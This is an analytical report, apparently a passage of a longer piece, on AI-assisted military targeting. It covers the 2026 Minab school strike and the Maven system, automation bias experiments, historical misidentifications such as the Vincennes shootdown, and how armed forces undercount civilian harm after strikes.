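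After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies or facts that would disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that these checks had already caught some anomalies. This shows that such checks were technically possible, but not that Palantir had a duty to provide them earlier. Nobody has published how many outdated records the checks miss.

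A check limited to the connected databases would also have missed the 2019 remark. Some targeting experts therefore hope for automated comparisons with public sources such as Google Maps, and the Pentagon introduced an AI project of this kind in June.

There is less evidence for the popular claim that a chatbot chose the school. The Decoder reported that Claude, Anthropic's language model, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reported that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not create targets directly. Neither report shows that Claude picked out the school, and the false label was already in the government's records before Maven processed them.

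Outdated records can also cause disasters without modern AI. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The CIA had relied on outdated maps and poor methods, and wrongly concluded that the building was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because the agency's workforce was "spread thin".

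In both Belgrade and Minab, one agency supplied a false identification and those who received it assumed it had been checked. Belgrade therefore supports the view that the Minab mistake was human and institutional at root. It is also consistent with the finding of overreliance, which concerns why nobody caught an old mistake in 2026. Software that condenses hours of list-making into minutes gives people fewer chances to look at the building and wonder about the playground. It also increases the number of records that have to be right. If 1 percent of 1,000 first-day targets had outdated labels, ten sites would be wrong.

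Most plausibly, people created the false record and failed to correct it, and misplaced trust in Maven, together with the rush, then made it less likely to be caught. On the role of trust and haste, the September account deserves more weight than the March denials because it comes from officials with direct knowledge of the investigation after months of work. But those officials remain anonymous, and people who work for the Pentagon may prefer an account that shares the blame with a contractor. Even if Maven had a large part in the failure, the evidence so far concerns what its users expected of it and does not establish a malfunction.

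### The UN finding and the American response

The UN mission, a panel of independent experts led by the Bangladeshi jurist Sara Hossain, published its report on 17 September 2026. It had interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, videos and weapon fragments. The United States did not answer its requests for information, according to NHPR's *U.N.-backed experts cite possible U.S. war crimes in Iran* (2026).

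The mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It argued that American forces had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and had gone ahead while aware of a substantial risk that the building was civilian. The mission considered this reckless rather than merely negligent, but it did not accuse the forces of knowingly attacking children.

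*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, differs from the other accounts on one detail. It says the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site. That would be a separate failure, because it concerns one person's whereabouts and not the use of a building. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg and The New York Times attributed the strike to the old label.

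Just Security's analysis, written when only preliminary findings had emerged, takes a narrower view of criminal guilt. It argues that the failure to verify the target broke the law of war, but that a war crime under the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge. Relying on an old database entry would fall well short of that. The analysis treats dereliction of duty, an offence under American military law, as a more realistic charge.

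The warnings that CNN later reported strengthen the mission's case for recklessness, since a commander who ignores a warning about old data knows of some risk. They are much weaker evidence of intent, because a commander who receives only a general warning that records are out of date may not know that one of the buildings is a school.

The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. President Trump first blamed Iran, which has no Tomahawks. In June he said, "I don't think it was us," and in July he said that nobody would ever be able to say what had happened. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, had already acknowledged in May that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the United States "does not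 target civilians", which does not answer the charge of recklessness.

An Air Force general from outside CENTCOM led the military's investigation and submitted a first version of the report in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* cited sources who said top Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections. The Pentagon replied that the investigation was ongoing. It had apparently not released the report by early December. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress would require the Pentagon to hand it over. Publication could help settle whether the Minab entry carried a warning about its age and, if so, who saw it.

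## Why people accept what the system tells them

Officials said that some of the American staff who handled the Minab target expected Maven to warn them about old intelligence, and that it did not. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice, such as a false target label, or to miss a problem because the machine gave no warning. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, of rejecting a machine's advice when it is right.

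Civilians can die when an officer accepts a false label or dismisses a correct one. An officer may bomb a delivery van because the system labeled it a "missile launcher", or because they didn't believe the system when it correctly labeled the van.

### What discourages checking

Checking a system's output takes time, and the people who do it usually have other work. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, a 2025 paper on drones that fly alongside piloted jets, gives the example of a pilot whose drone offers a list of targets during a fight. If one of the targets is really an airliner, the pilot may not notice in the rush.

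Time pressure makes people more likely to accept a system's wrong answers. *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) describes research at the Wharton business school in which people followed an AI assistant's wrong answers about three quarters of the time. A 30-second limit roughly tripled the odds that they would do so. If the odds were 3 to 1 without the limit, tripling them would raise the share of wrong answers followed from 75 to 90 percent. The participants, who were ordinary AI users rather than soldiers, also became more confident in their answers after the AI had misled them.

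A clean display gives people less reason to check. A colleague who is unsure may hesitate, but a coordinate on a screen looks the same whether the evidence behind it is strong or weak. In Israel, reports to senior leaders did not indicate how the intelligence had been derived, according to the NZ Herald. A leader who doesn't know that a judgement came from software won't know to ask how often the software is wrong.

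People also become less vigilant when a system has worked well in the past. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more of these errors with automation that was always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varied. Relying more on a better machine is sensible, but past experience is weaker evidence of reliability than it feels. A system that is wrong 6 percent of the time would still produce fifty correct outputs in a row about one time in twenty, and someone who saw that run might conclude that the system never fails.

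*From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a 2026 review of research on people working with AI, concludes that trust falls quickly after errors and recovers slowly. But people who approve targets often never find out that a target was wrong, so their trust may survive many errors.

People are more comfortable agreeing with the system when it is unclear who is responsible for the outcome. In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe "moral buffering", in which people feel less guilt about a bad outcome because they can share the blame with a machine or with the superiors who authorised its use. An officer who wrongly overrules the software has nobody to share the blame with.

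Finally, people check less carefully when they think someone else has checked. Suppose one careful reviewer catches 70 percent of wrong targets. Three such reviewers working independently would miss less than 3 percent. But if each relies on the other two and catches only 30 percent, the three together would miss 34 percent, more than the 30 percent that one careful reviewer would miss alone.

### Experiments with the public

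*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the shape of its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was right.

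Participants changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. People who knew a little about AI were the most likely to switch after AI advice, with an estimated chance of 25 percent, compared with 20 percent for those with the least background in AI and 16 percent for those with the most. Harder rounds raised the chance of switching by three or four percentage points, and telling people that the AI had been extensively tested raised it by less than two.

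These effects are small, and switching was not always a mistake, since much of the advice was right. The task resembles a junior operator's job of recognising aircraft quickly. It is much less like approving a strike on a building, where the officer has a folder of intelligence, can ask colleagues and usually has more than ten seconds.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much stronger deference. Participants were shown eight aerial images for about two thirds of a second each, with a symbol marking each image as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its opinion, and they answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. Participants did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

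| | Laboratory experiment (135 people) | Online experiment (423 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the robot's opinion | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

Accuracy fell because participants in the laboratory were choosing between two answers and began with the right one 72 percent of the time. When a robot giving random advice disagreed with them, it was therefore wrong about 72 percent of the time.

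When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answer also became about 16 points more confident on a 100-point scale, even though its agreement was random and so was no evidence that they were right. The robot's appearance mattered little. In the online experiment, people changed their answers 68 percent of the time for a talking humanoid and 65 percent of the time for a machine that gave its opinion in a text box.

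Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that the task does not resemble how armed forces identify targets. The participants were not soldiers, could not look at the images again and never learned whether they had been right. The online participants rated the robot as more capable than themselves. Following a more capable adviser makes sense, so their mistake was believing without evidence that the robot was more capable. An officer who has never seen a system's error rate could easily make the same mistake.

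### Experiments with soldiers and cadets

Lushenko (2024) reports in *Trust but verify* that American service members doubt the merits of teaming up with AI. In tests several years ago by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, at least one fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant because he was convinced it would endanger him, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*.

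Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the results with those of 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. After adjusting for differences such as practice scores, they estimated that cadets switched to the AI's answer 8 percent of the time when it was wrong, against 18 percent for the public. (The paper also gives 3.9 and 9.0 percent, but those are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including rounds in which the AI was right.)

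This is encouraging, though it doesn't show that military training made the difference. The cadets were volunteers, took the test three years later than the public and were much better at it, getting 77 percent of the practice rounds right while the public got 52 percent, hardly better than guessing. Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested. The description had no bearing on whether the advice was right in this experiment, though switching more often would be sensible if it did.

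The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and cites this as evidence that aversion is more common than automation bias. But the number of rounds counted almost exactly matches the number of easier rounds with AI advice, so the 45 percent seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. If so, the figure greatly overstates aversion.

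*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, provides better evidence of aversion. The researchers built a close replica of a real AI military targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI for Military Support* that participants tended to distrust the AI's recommendations, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage. Adding explanations reduced the distrust and led participants to consider the recommendations more thoughtfully.

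In a 2026 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, a researcher who appears to have worked on the Israeli study argues that people often claim, without evidence, that automation bias affects targeting. The criticism is fair, since most accounts of soldiers approving whatever the software suggests are based on interviews. The Israeli study also used participants and software closer to those in real targeting than the other experiments did.

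The University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes* describes a planned survey with simulated decisions. Unlike someone doing wartime work, a participant who weighs a few simulated strikes has no commander demanding more targets and no long run of earlier approvals. The same person could be wary in the experiment and careless after reviewing hundreds of names, so the study doesn't refute the Israeli officers who described 20-second checks of Lavender's results. Explanations of a system's recommendations also don't help if they make people accept wrong recommendations as readily as right ones, because that replaces aversion to the system with automation bias.

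In Australia, Dobos and colleagues found no detectable effect of AI advice on decisions to shoot. They showed 81 trainee officers short films in which a stranger approached friendly troops, and the officers had to decide whether to fire a simulated remote gun. Some films carried labels like those of an object detector, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither the presence of labels nor their accuracy made a statistically significant difference to whether the officers decided correctly. With 81 participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The officers had also been warned that the labels might be wrong, and real users may not get that warning.

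Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, studied 62 American cadets in a realistic command exercise. Each cadet had worked with an adviser for three months, which was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets faced an imaginary choice between the lives of soldiers and civilians. When the adviser recommended minimising total deaths, which meant sacrificing more civilians, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of those 30 changed again.

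The advice concerned values, so it could not be judged correct or incorrect. Every cadet received advice, with no comparison group, so some of those who changed their minds might have done so anyway. But the robot and the human had almost the same influence, so part of what looks like deference to machines may be deference to advice from any source.

The experiments also differ in how well participants could judge for themselves. The Australian cadets could see whether the stranger held a rifle or a camera, and they ignored the labels. In the missile experiments, participants could no longer see the marked image, and most followed the robot. Those who did had been less sure of their first answer (average confidence about 50 out of 100) than those who kept it (about 66). An officer who approves a building from its coordinates and a one-line description can't see what is inside, and so is closer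 to the people with the robot. The evidence suggests that overreliance is most likely when a reviewer has no independent way to check, which is also when it is most dangerous.

### The USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 flew towards it. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people, as the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported.

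The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the plane correctly. According to Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines*, its data reportedly showed an aircraft at 12,000 feet, climbing, at about 400 miles an hour. The crew misread the data, and their version became the official one. Soon after the attack, Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told the public that Aegis had tracked the plane at 7,500 feet, descending, at 520 miles an hour.

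The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew* reports that Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, concluded that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role. The crew were in their first battle and expected an attack, so confirmation bias may explain why they thought the plane was descending. The captain, Will Rogers, ordered the missile launch based on these readings. He had apparently treated the plane as hostile until someone proved otherwise. Crowe later said that Rogers never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the plane was not joining the fight.

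Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as an example of algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis identified the plane as a civilian airliner and the crew rejected that identification. The 1988 news accounts support only the narrower claim that Aegis recorded the plane's height, speed and climb correctly. They give no sign that anyone distrusted the computer, and the crew apparently thought they were reporting what it showed. The case is still strong evidence that a human decision-maker can make a machine's output less accurate.

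Automation contributed more directly to two accidents in 2003 involving Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. Horowitz and Kahn recount that failures in its automated tracking and identification helped to cause three deaths. The organisation had usually relied on the automatic settings. Trusting the machine as a general rule failed with Patriot, just as trusting the operator would have failed on the Vincennes.

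### What human approval can catch

Armed forces often answer worries about automation by pointing out that a human approves every strike. In Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, retired Lieutenant General David Deptula said the critical distinction is whether AI supports or controls the sequence of decisions leading to a strike. That distinction matters for deciding who is responsible, but an officer who formally controls the decision may still have only the software's information to go on.

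At a hearing in Washington in September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate its results (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The figure of 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, or one every 86 seconds, seems to support them. The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, declared under oath that US forces had used AI to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, a slower pace of one every 173 seconds.

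These numbers measure the pace of the strikes and not how long anyone spent reviewing a target. A factory that finishes a car every minute doesn't build each car in a minute, because many workers are busy on many cars at once. Staff can likewise review targets in parallel, and can start long before the first strike. The average review time depends on how many people review and for how long:

| Assumed arrangement for 1,000 targets | Average time per target |
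|---|---|
| One person approves them all in 24 hours, without a break | 86 seconds |
| Twenty people share them over the same 24 hours | 29 minutes |
| Fifty people share them over ten 12-hour days before the war | 6 hours |

The pace alone therefore can't show that reviewers were careless. It does limit how long anyone who had to approve every target personally on the day could spend on each one, and staff can't prepare in advance for targets that appear only during the fighting. To find out how carefully people reviewed the targets, investigators would need records of who opened each file, how long they spent on it and what evidence they looked at.

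The share of targets that reviewers approve is also a poor measure of how well they check them. Suppose that software proposes 1,000 targets and 50 are wrong. A perfect reviewer would reject those 50 and approve 950. A reviewer who rejected 50 at random, without reading anything, would also approve 950, but on average 47.5 of the approved targets would be wrong.

Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* argues that a last-moment human override is the least trustworthy way to correct an algorithm's errors in combat, because time is short and information incomplete. The Vincennes case supports this. Uruzgan is a partial counterexample. A military lawyer who was neither under fire nor operating the drone watched the same video as the crew and saw no hostile act, but his advice did not stop the attack. A late check can therefore work if the reviewer has some distance from the fight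 and the warning reaches the person who can stop the strike.

Reviewers have to find faults in plans that software can produce much faster than people can. In DASH-2, the second in a series of US Air Force trials in 2025, six industry teams and one Air Force team built software to match aircraft and weapons to given targets. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to produce three. The software was therefore about 400 times faster per plan.

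But some of the plans would not have worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* gives the example of a plan that used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. Clouds can block the heat these weapons follow. The plan might name a real target, a suitable aircraft and a weapon within range, and each entry would look correct by itself. To catch the fault, a reviewer would have to know how the weapon finds its target, check the weather and connect the two.

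Careful checking can use up much of the time that the software saves. To check all ten plans within the 16 minutes that the human staff needed, a reviewer could spend no more than about 95 seconds on each. If that is enough time, the result is ten checked plans instead of three. At five minutes per plan, the checks would take 50 minutes.

The teams had only two weeks to write their software, so the faults are weak evidence of how a finished product would perform. The Air Force said AI had made planning seven times faster in an earlier trial, with no more mistakes than humans made. Both trials concerned how to attack targets, not whether the targets were lawful.

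According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, Major General Luke Cropsey, who runs the Air Force's command-and-control programmes, told a conference panel that it helps to start with narrow uses, where operators still have "a fairly good intuition" of what the results should look like. An experienced planner has that intuition about clouds and infrared weapons, but not about whether a particular building in Minab is a barracks or a school.

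## Why mistakes are undercounted after strikes

Officers can learn how far to trust a targeting system only if they find out which of its targets were wrong. After most air strikes, they never find out. The routine check, battle damage assessment, covers whether the weapon hit its aim point and hurt the enemy. It relies heavily on aerial video, so it often misses the same things as the surveillance used to choose the target. Hathaway and Khan found that American staff often looked for civilian harm only after someone alleged it.

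Khan first described the Pentagon files behind their study in a December 2021 New York Times investigation, which The Pulitzer Prizes reprints on its *Finalist* page.

### How a wrong target becomes a recorded success

In November 2016, a US special operations task force was looking for an explosives factory north of Raqqa, Syria. It saw white bags in a walled compound and judged that they held ammonium nitrate, a bomb ingredient. It then struck a truck that had left the compound and thought it saw secondary explosions, meaning blasts from explosives at the target. The task force took these as confirmation and got approval to bomb three buildings.

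The military reviewed the attack after online reports of civilian deaths. According to Hathaway and Khan, the reviewers found no ammonium nitrate and no secondary explosions. A nearby building had reflected the first blast, and the "factory" was probably a cotton gin. (The task force still considered it a lawful target because ISIS earned money from cotton.) Without the online reports, the supposed secondary explosions would probably have stayed in the records as proof that the intelligence was right. The team in Kabul made a similar mistake about the fireball from Zemari Ahmadi's car.

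The military can also record the death of someone who is still alive. In 2016, American officials confirmed to Australia that a strike in Mosul had killed Neil Prakash, an Australian recruiter for ISIS. Months later, he was found trying to cross into Turkey. The strike had killed four civilians. Hathaway and Khan found at least four strikes in which an important target was absent or survived. Such mistakes come to light because the targets are well known and reappear, but few people would notice a similar mistake about an unnamed fighter.

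The largest errors occur when the military counts dead civilians as fighters. In July 2016, American forces bombed three supposed staging areas near the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar and reported killing 85 ISIS fighters. A military investigation later accepted that between 7 and 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might have died. The journalist Azmat Khan went there in 2018, collected names and concluded that more than 120 villagers had died in four houses where they were sheltering. Residents said ISIS had not been near the houses, which would mean the military was wrong to count any of the 85 as fighters.

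The count also depends on how officials count people whose status they don't know. After a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, CENTCOM at first counted 80 dead: 16 fighters, 4 civilians and 60 others it did not classify as civilians, partly because women and children in ISIS sometimes fought. On those figures, civilians could have made up 5 to 80 percent of the dead. A later Army investigation settled on 53 fighters, one of them a child, and 4 civilians, according to TRT World's *US absolves itself from civilian killings in Syria strike*.

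If officials treat everyone killed in a strike as a terrorist, the civilian count will be zero however poor the intelligence was. Turse (2026), in *Total Whitewash*, cites officials who said that the Pentagon's report on 2025 listed no civilian deaths from its attacks on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific. Those attacks killed more than 120 people that year. The Trump administration calls the dead "narcoterrorists", though a senior officer reportedly told a classified briefing that some people on the first boat may have been victims of human trafficking.

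### What a 2 percent error rate can hide

Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes on targets chosen with a tool, and 20 hit the wrong target. If people discover only one in ten of these mistakes, the force will learn of 2 and record the other 18 as successes. Its records will show an error rate of 2 percent, when the true rate is 20 percent.

$$\text{recorded error rate} = \text{true error rate} \times \text{share of errors discovered}$$

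A commander who sees only the recorded rate can't tell these four situations apart:

| Wrong strikes out of 100 | Share discovered | Recorded error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 2% |
| 4 | Half | 2% |
| 20 | One in ten | 2% |
| 40 | One in twenty | 2% |

The recorded error rate can also fall without any improvement in the tool. If the force cuts its investigators and discovers one wrong strike in twenty instead of one in ten, the recorded rate for the same 20 mistakes in 100 strikes will fall from 2 percent to 1 percent.

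An earlier study suggests that a gap this large is realistic. Khan and a sociologist investigated 103 air strikes in an area of northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed a civilian. Khan told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that this was 31 times the rate the Pentagon claimed, which implies an official rate of about one strike in 155. These figures don't measure how often the target was wrong, because a bomb that hits a real fighter can also kill a passer-by.

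Undiscovered mistakes would mislead engineers who used strike records to test new software. If a force struck 100 targets approved by a tool, 20 of them wrongly, and discovered only 2 of the mistakes, its records would list the other 18 as real targets. A new program that correctly approved the 80 real targets and rejected the 20 wrong ones would therefore score only 82 percent against those records. The old tool, which approved all 100, would score 98 percent, so the force would have reason to keep the worse tool.

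New software trained on these records would also learn to repeat the old tool's mistakes, because 18 of the 98 strikes labeled "correct" would be examples of them. It isn't publicly known whether the US military trains or tests software on records like these. In Israel, people whom the software had flagged were reportedly recorded as terrorists if a strike killed them, which would produce this kind of data.

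The American casualty files would be a poor source for engineers trying to correct mistakes. Hathaway and Khan found that the forms had no boxes for the causes of a mistake and that many records were incomplete or missing attachments, so engineers could not easily identify the strikes that went wrong because someone misread a video.

### What the Pentagon's files contain

Khan received 1,311 of at least 2,866 assessments of reported civilian harm, covering strikes between September 2014 and January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning that the strike more likely than not harmed civilians. Reporters visited the sites of 60 of these incidents. At 35 of them, they found the exact place of impact and survivors or witnesses. They also visited about three dozen sites where the military had rejected the report or not yet assessed it.

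| | Credible cases in the files | Sites visited by reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Misidentification was a factor | 4% | 17% |
| Failure to detect civilians was a factor | About 20% | 37% |
| Children were among the dead or injured | 27% | 62% |

The gap is widest for misidentification, as one would expect from a review based on video. Footage may show a child's body but will rarely show that a dead man was a farmer. Larry Lewis, who later co-wrote the CNA report on AI and civilian harm, made a similar point in a dissenting footnote to a 2018 study for the Joint Chiefs of Staff. He and a colleague wrote that, with few troops on the ground, military reports would probably undercount misidentifications systematically.

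The ground figures are rough. If they come from the 35 sites, 17 percent is six cases, and sampling error alone means the underlying share could be anywhere from about 8 to 33 percent. Even 8 percent is twice the military's figure.

Investigators visited the strike site in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two. In many cases, the unit that carried out the strike also assessed it. Fewer than 12 percent of the credible cases led to a recommendation for a full investigation. A senior official told Khan that inside the military "you would almost never know" that you had misidentified a target.

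Investigators relied mainly on video, which was often too short to be useful. On 6 January 2017, a planned strike on a supposed ISIS headquarters in the Zerai district of Mosul killed 16 civilians, including three children of a man named Rafi Al Iraqi. The military rejected the report of their deaths because its footage, which lasted 82 seconds, showed no dead or injured civilians. Rescuers in places like Mosul often waited before approaching, for fear of a second strike, so a video that short would probably look the same whether the building had held 16 civilians or none.

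The strike team's messages mentioned someone helping a wounded man out of the ruins, but the team had assumed he was an ISIS fighter. The Pentagon acknowledged the 16 deaths in September 2020, after years of inquiries from The Times.

Sometimes the military had no footage. It closed a report of 12 civilian deaths in al-Bab, Syria, because it had neither video nor message logs for its three strikes in the area. The public statement cited "insufficient information" without mentioning that the missing information was the military's own. In another case, an officer who had seen only a few seconds of video was about to reject a report, but kept asking for the full video and eventually got it. It showed civilians caught in the blast.

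Footage may sometimes be missing on purpose. An analyst who captured strike imagery told Khan that superiors would often have the cameras pointed elsewhere: "they knew if they'd just hit a bad target". This is one anonymous person's account, but if it is true, the worst strikes are less likely than others to have usable video.

Most of the rejected reports never reached a video review. The military dismissed more than half because it found no matching strike in its logs, or too many possible matches, and about a quarter because they lacked details such as a specific location. Some of these rejections were presumably right, since other forces were also bombing Iraq and Syria. But the logs were unreliable. The cotton gin was 11 kilometres north of Raqqa, but the military gave Airwars coordinates more than 100 kilometres south-east of the city and described them as accurate to within 100 metres.

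Outside investigations made the official count more accurate. About 37 percent of the credible cases began with work on the ground by journalists or other organisations, and the military's death tolls in those cases roughly matched the outside findings. In the other cases it checked, The Times found nearly twice as many civilian deaths as the military had acknowledged.

### How reporters corrected the account of the Kabul strike

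The US military publicly defended the August 2021 Kabul strike as "righteous". Human Rights Watch recounts that The New York Times published its reconstruction of Ahmadi's day on 10 September, and that the Pentagon called the strike a "horrible mistake" a week later. The reporters had worked from the office camera footage and interviews.

It is unclear how much credit the press deserves. Hathaway and Khan cite a CENTCOM investigation report dated 8 September, two days before the article, so the military may already have been close to the same conclusion. The article did at least make the original story very hard to maintain.

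Kabul was also unusually easy to check because it had reporters and working cameras, and an American aid group could vouch for the victim. Khan later visited 15 households in Barang, a farming hamlet in southern Afghanistan, and found that they had lost an average of five civilian relatives each, mostly in air strikes. The Pentagon had mentioned none of the incidents in its press releases. Most residents said they had never spoken to a journalist before.

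### How the military rejected the Barisha claim

Barakat, the farm labourer who lost an arm near Barisha in 2019, reached journalists, but the military still rejected his claim that he and his two dead friends were civilians. It said the men had shown hostile intent by driving on towards American troops after warning shots.

NPR sued to obtain the military's assessment of the case. *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (NPR, 2023) reports that an aircraft fired the warning shots 15 to 20 metres in front of the moving van. At 24 kilometres an hour on an unlit road at night, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react. Troops had also fired near the village earlier to keep people indoors, but Barakat said he and his friends had not seen this.

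Other parts of the military's case were also weak. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, which suggested that the van carried weapons, but reviewers could not determine what they were. An early report that the van had fired on helicopters was false. One analyst recommended adding a secret annex with any intelligence that the men were fighters, but CENTCOM later found no record that anyone had written it. The reviewers questioned whether NPR's sources were truthful but apparently contacted none of them, including Barakat.

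They also objected that photographs of the burnt van had no metadata, which can include the time and place a picture was taken. Facebook and WhatsApp remove it automatically. An Airwars researcher writes in Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* that the group found no requirement for metadata in the 1,300 earlier files. The objection has some merit because people can attach an old photograph to a new event, but the military knew it had hit a van there that night and did not need the photographs to prove it.

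Ryan Goodman, a former Defense Department legal adviser, told NPR that the review focused mainly on whether the troops had acted reasonably, not on whether they had been mistaken. Troops who reasonably mistake a labourer for an attacker may have broken no law, but a force that wants to know how often it misidentifies people still has to count the labourer as a false positive.

CENTCOM reopened the case after NPR's reporting. In August 2024, CENTCOM was "nearing the end" of the new review, according to NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024), but it does not appear to have announced a result since. Unless it reverses the finding, the vehicle that Maven reportedly flagged will stay in the official record as an enemy vehicle.

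### Why the military doubts outside reports

The military has some good reasons for caution about reports of civilian deaths. Captain Bill Urban, a CENTCOM spokesman, told The Times that investigators may be unable to visit sites or interview people in hostile territory. The enemy also has reason to exaggerate civilian deaths, and ISIS's media agency often filmed bombed buildings for propaganda. But propaganda can contain real evidence. An ISIS video showed rescuers carrying limp bodies out of the ruins in Zerai.

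Witnesses make mistakes as well. After an attack on an electricity substation in Mosul in 2015, a witness correctly described three bombs but said that the third had fallen 15 minutes after the second and had not exploded. The military rejected the whole report because of this discrepancy, although an error about timing is only weak evidence that nobody died. The Times later found that at least 18 civilians had died, and the military accepted the case.

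Outside investigators can't see the intelligence behind a strike, and relatives may not know, or may not admit, that a dead man was a fighter. Reporters can reach only places that are safe enough to visit and where survivors remain. The Times also started mostly from reports of civilian harm, so its 17 percent figure is a share of harmful strikes and can't be used as an error rate for all strikes.

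Recent figures from Yemen show that an official count can come closer to outside estimates. In August 2026, the Pentagon acknowledged that three strikes there in April 2025 had killed 153 civilians, according to the Associated Press's *US strikes targeting Houthis killed 153 civilians in Yemen last year* (2026). The Pentagon used intelligence, imagery and public reports. Hiru News, a Sri Lankan outlet, reports that the assessors did not visit the sites or interview witnesses because the area was contested.

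Yemeni researchers visited several sites and conducted 59 interviews for Costs of War, a Brown University project that counted 208 civilian dead in the same campaign. The official figure is about three quarters of that, and Turse reports that another 15 attacks were still under review. But neither count measures how often strikes hit the wrong target. More than half of the deaths the Pentagon acknowledged came from a strike on an intended target, the port of Ras Isa.

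The U.S. military has much less capacity to find its mistakes in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, CENTCOM's commander, said in May 2026 that the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. He knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties after the United States had used 13,629 munitions. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents. The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026) reports that CENTCOM's civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, and that the Pentagon had abandoned a database for tracking civilian harm.

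Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Congress that the Pentagon remained committed to reducing civilian harm and suggested that reorganisation explained some of the disruption, according to Military Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* (2026). Whatever the reason for the cuts, so few people are looking for errors that one open investigation is almost no evidence that the targeting was accurate.

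## Checks to make before relying on surveillance

Armed forces discover few of their targeting mistakes after a strike, so they have to catch most of them beforehand. A commander or analyst can catch some by asking questions that overconfident staff will struggle to answer.

| Question | Error it can catch | Main cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did someone last check what this is? | An old judgement that looks new | Minutes to read the date, longer to act on it | Weak alone; commanders reportedly bypassed such warnings before Minab |
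| What do a current image and a public search show? | A building that has changed use | Minutes per site, plus satellite time | Limited; new checks in Maven have caught some anomalies |
| Where did each source get its information? | Copies or rumours counted as confirmation | Hours, and access to secret sources | Sound in probability theory, without a field trial |
| How often is this tool wrong in today's conditions? | Confidence scores that no longer match accuracy | A hand-checked sample for each new setting | Good, from tests of detectors |
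| What would make us drop the identification? | Harmless behaviour that the team reads as hostile | A few minutes | Mixed, from tests of a related technique |
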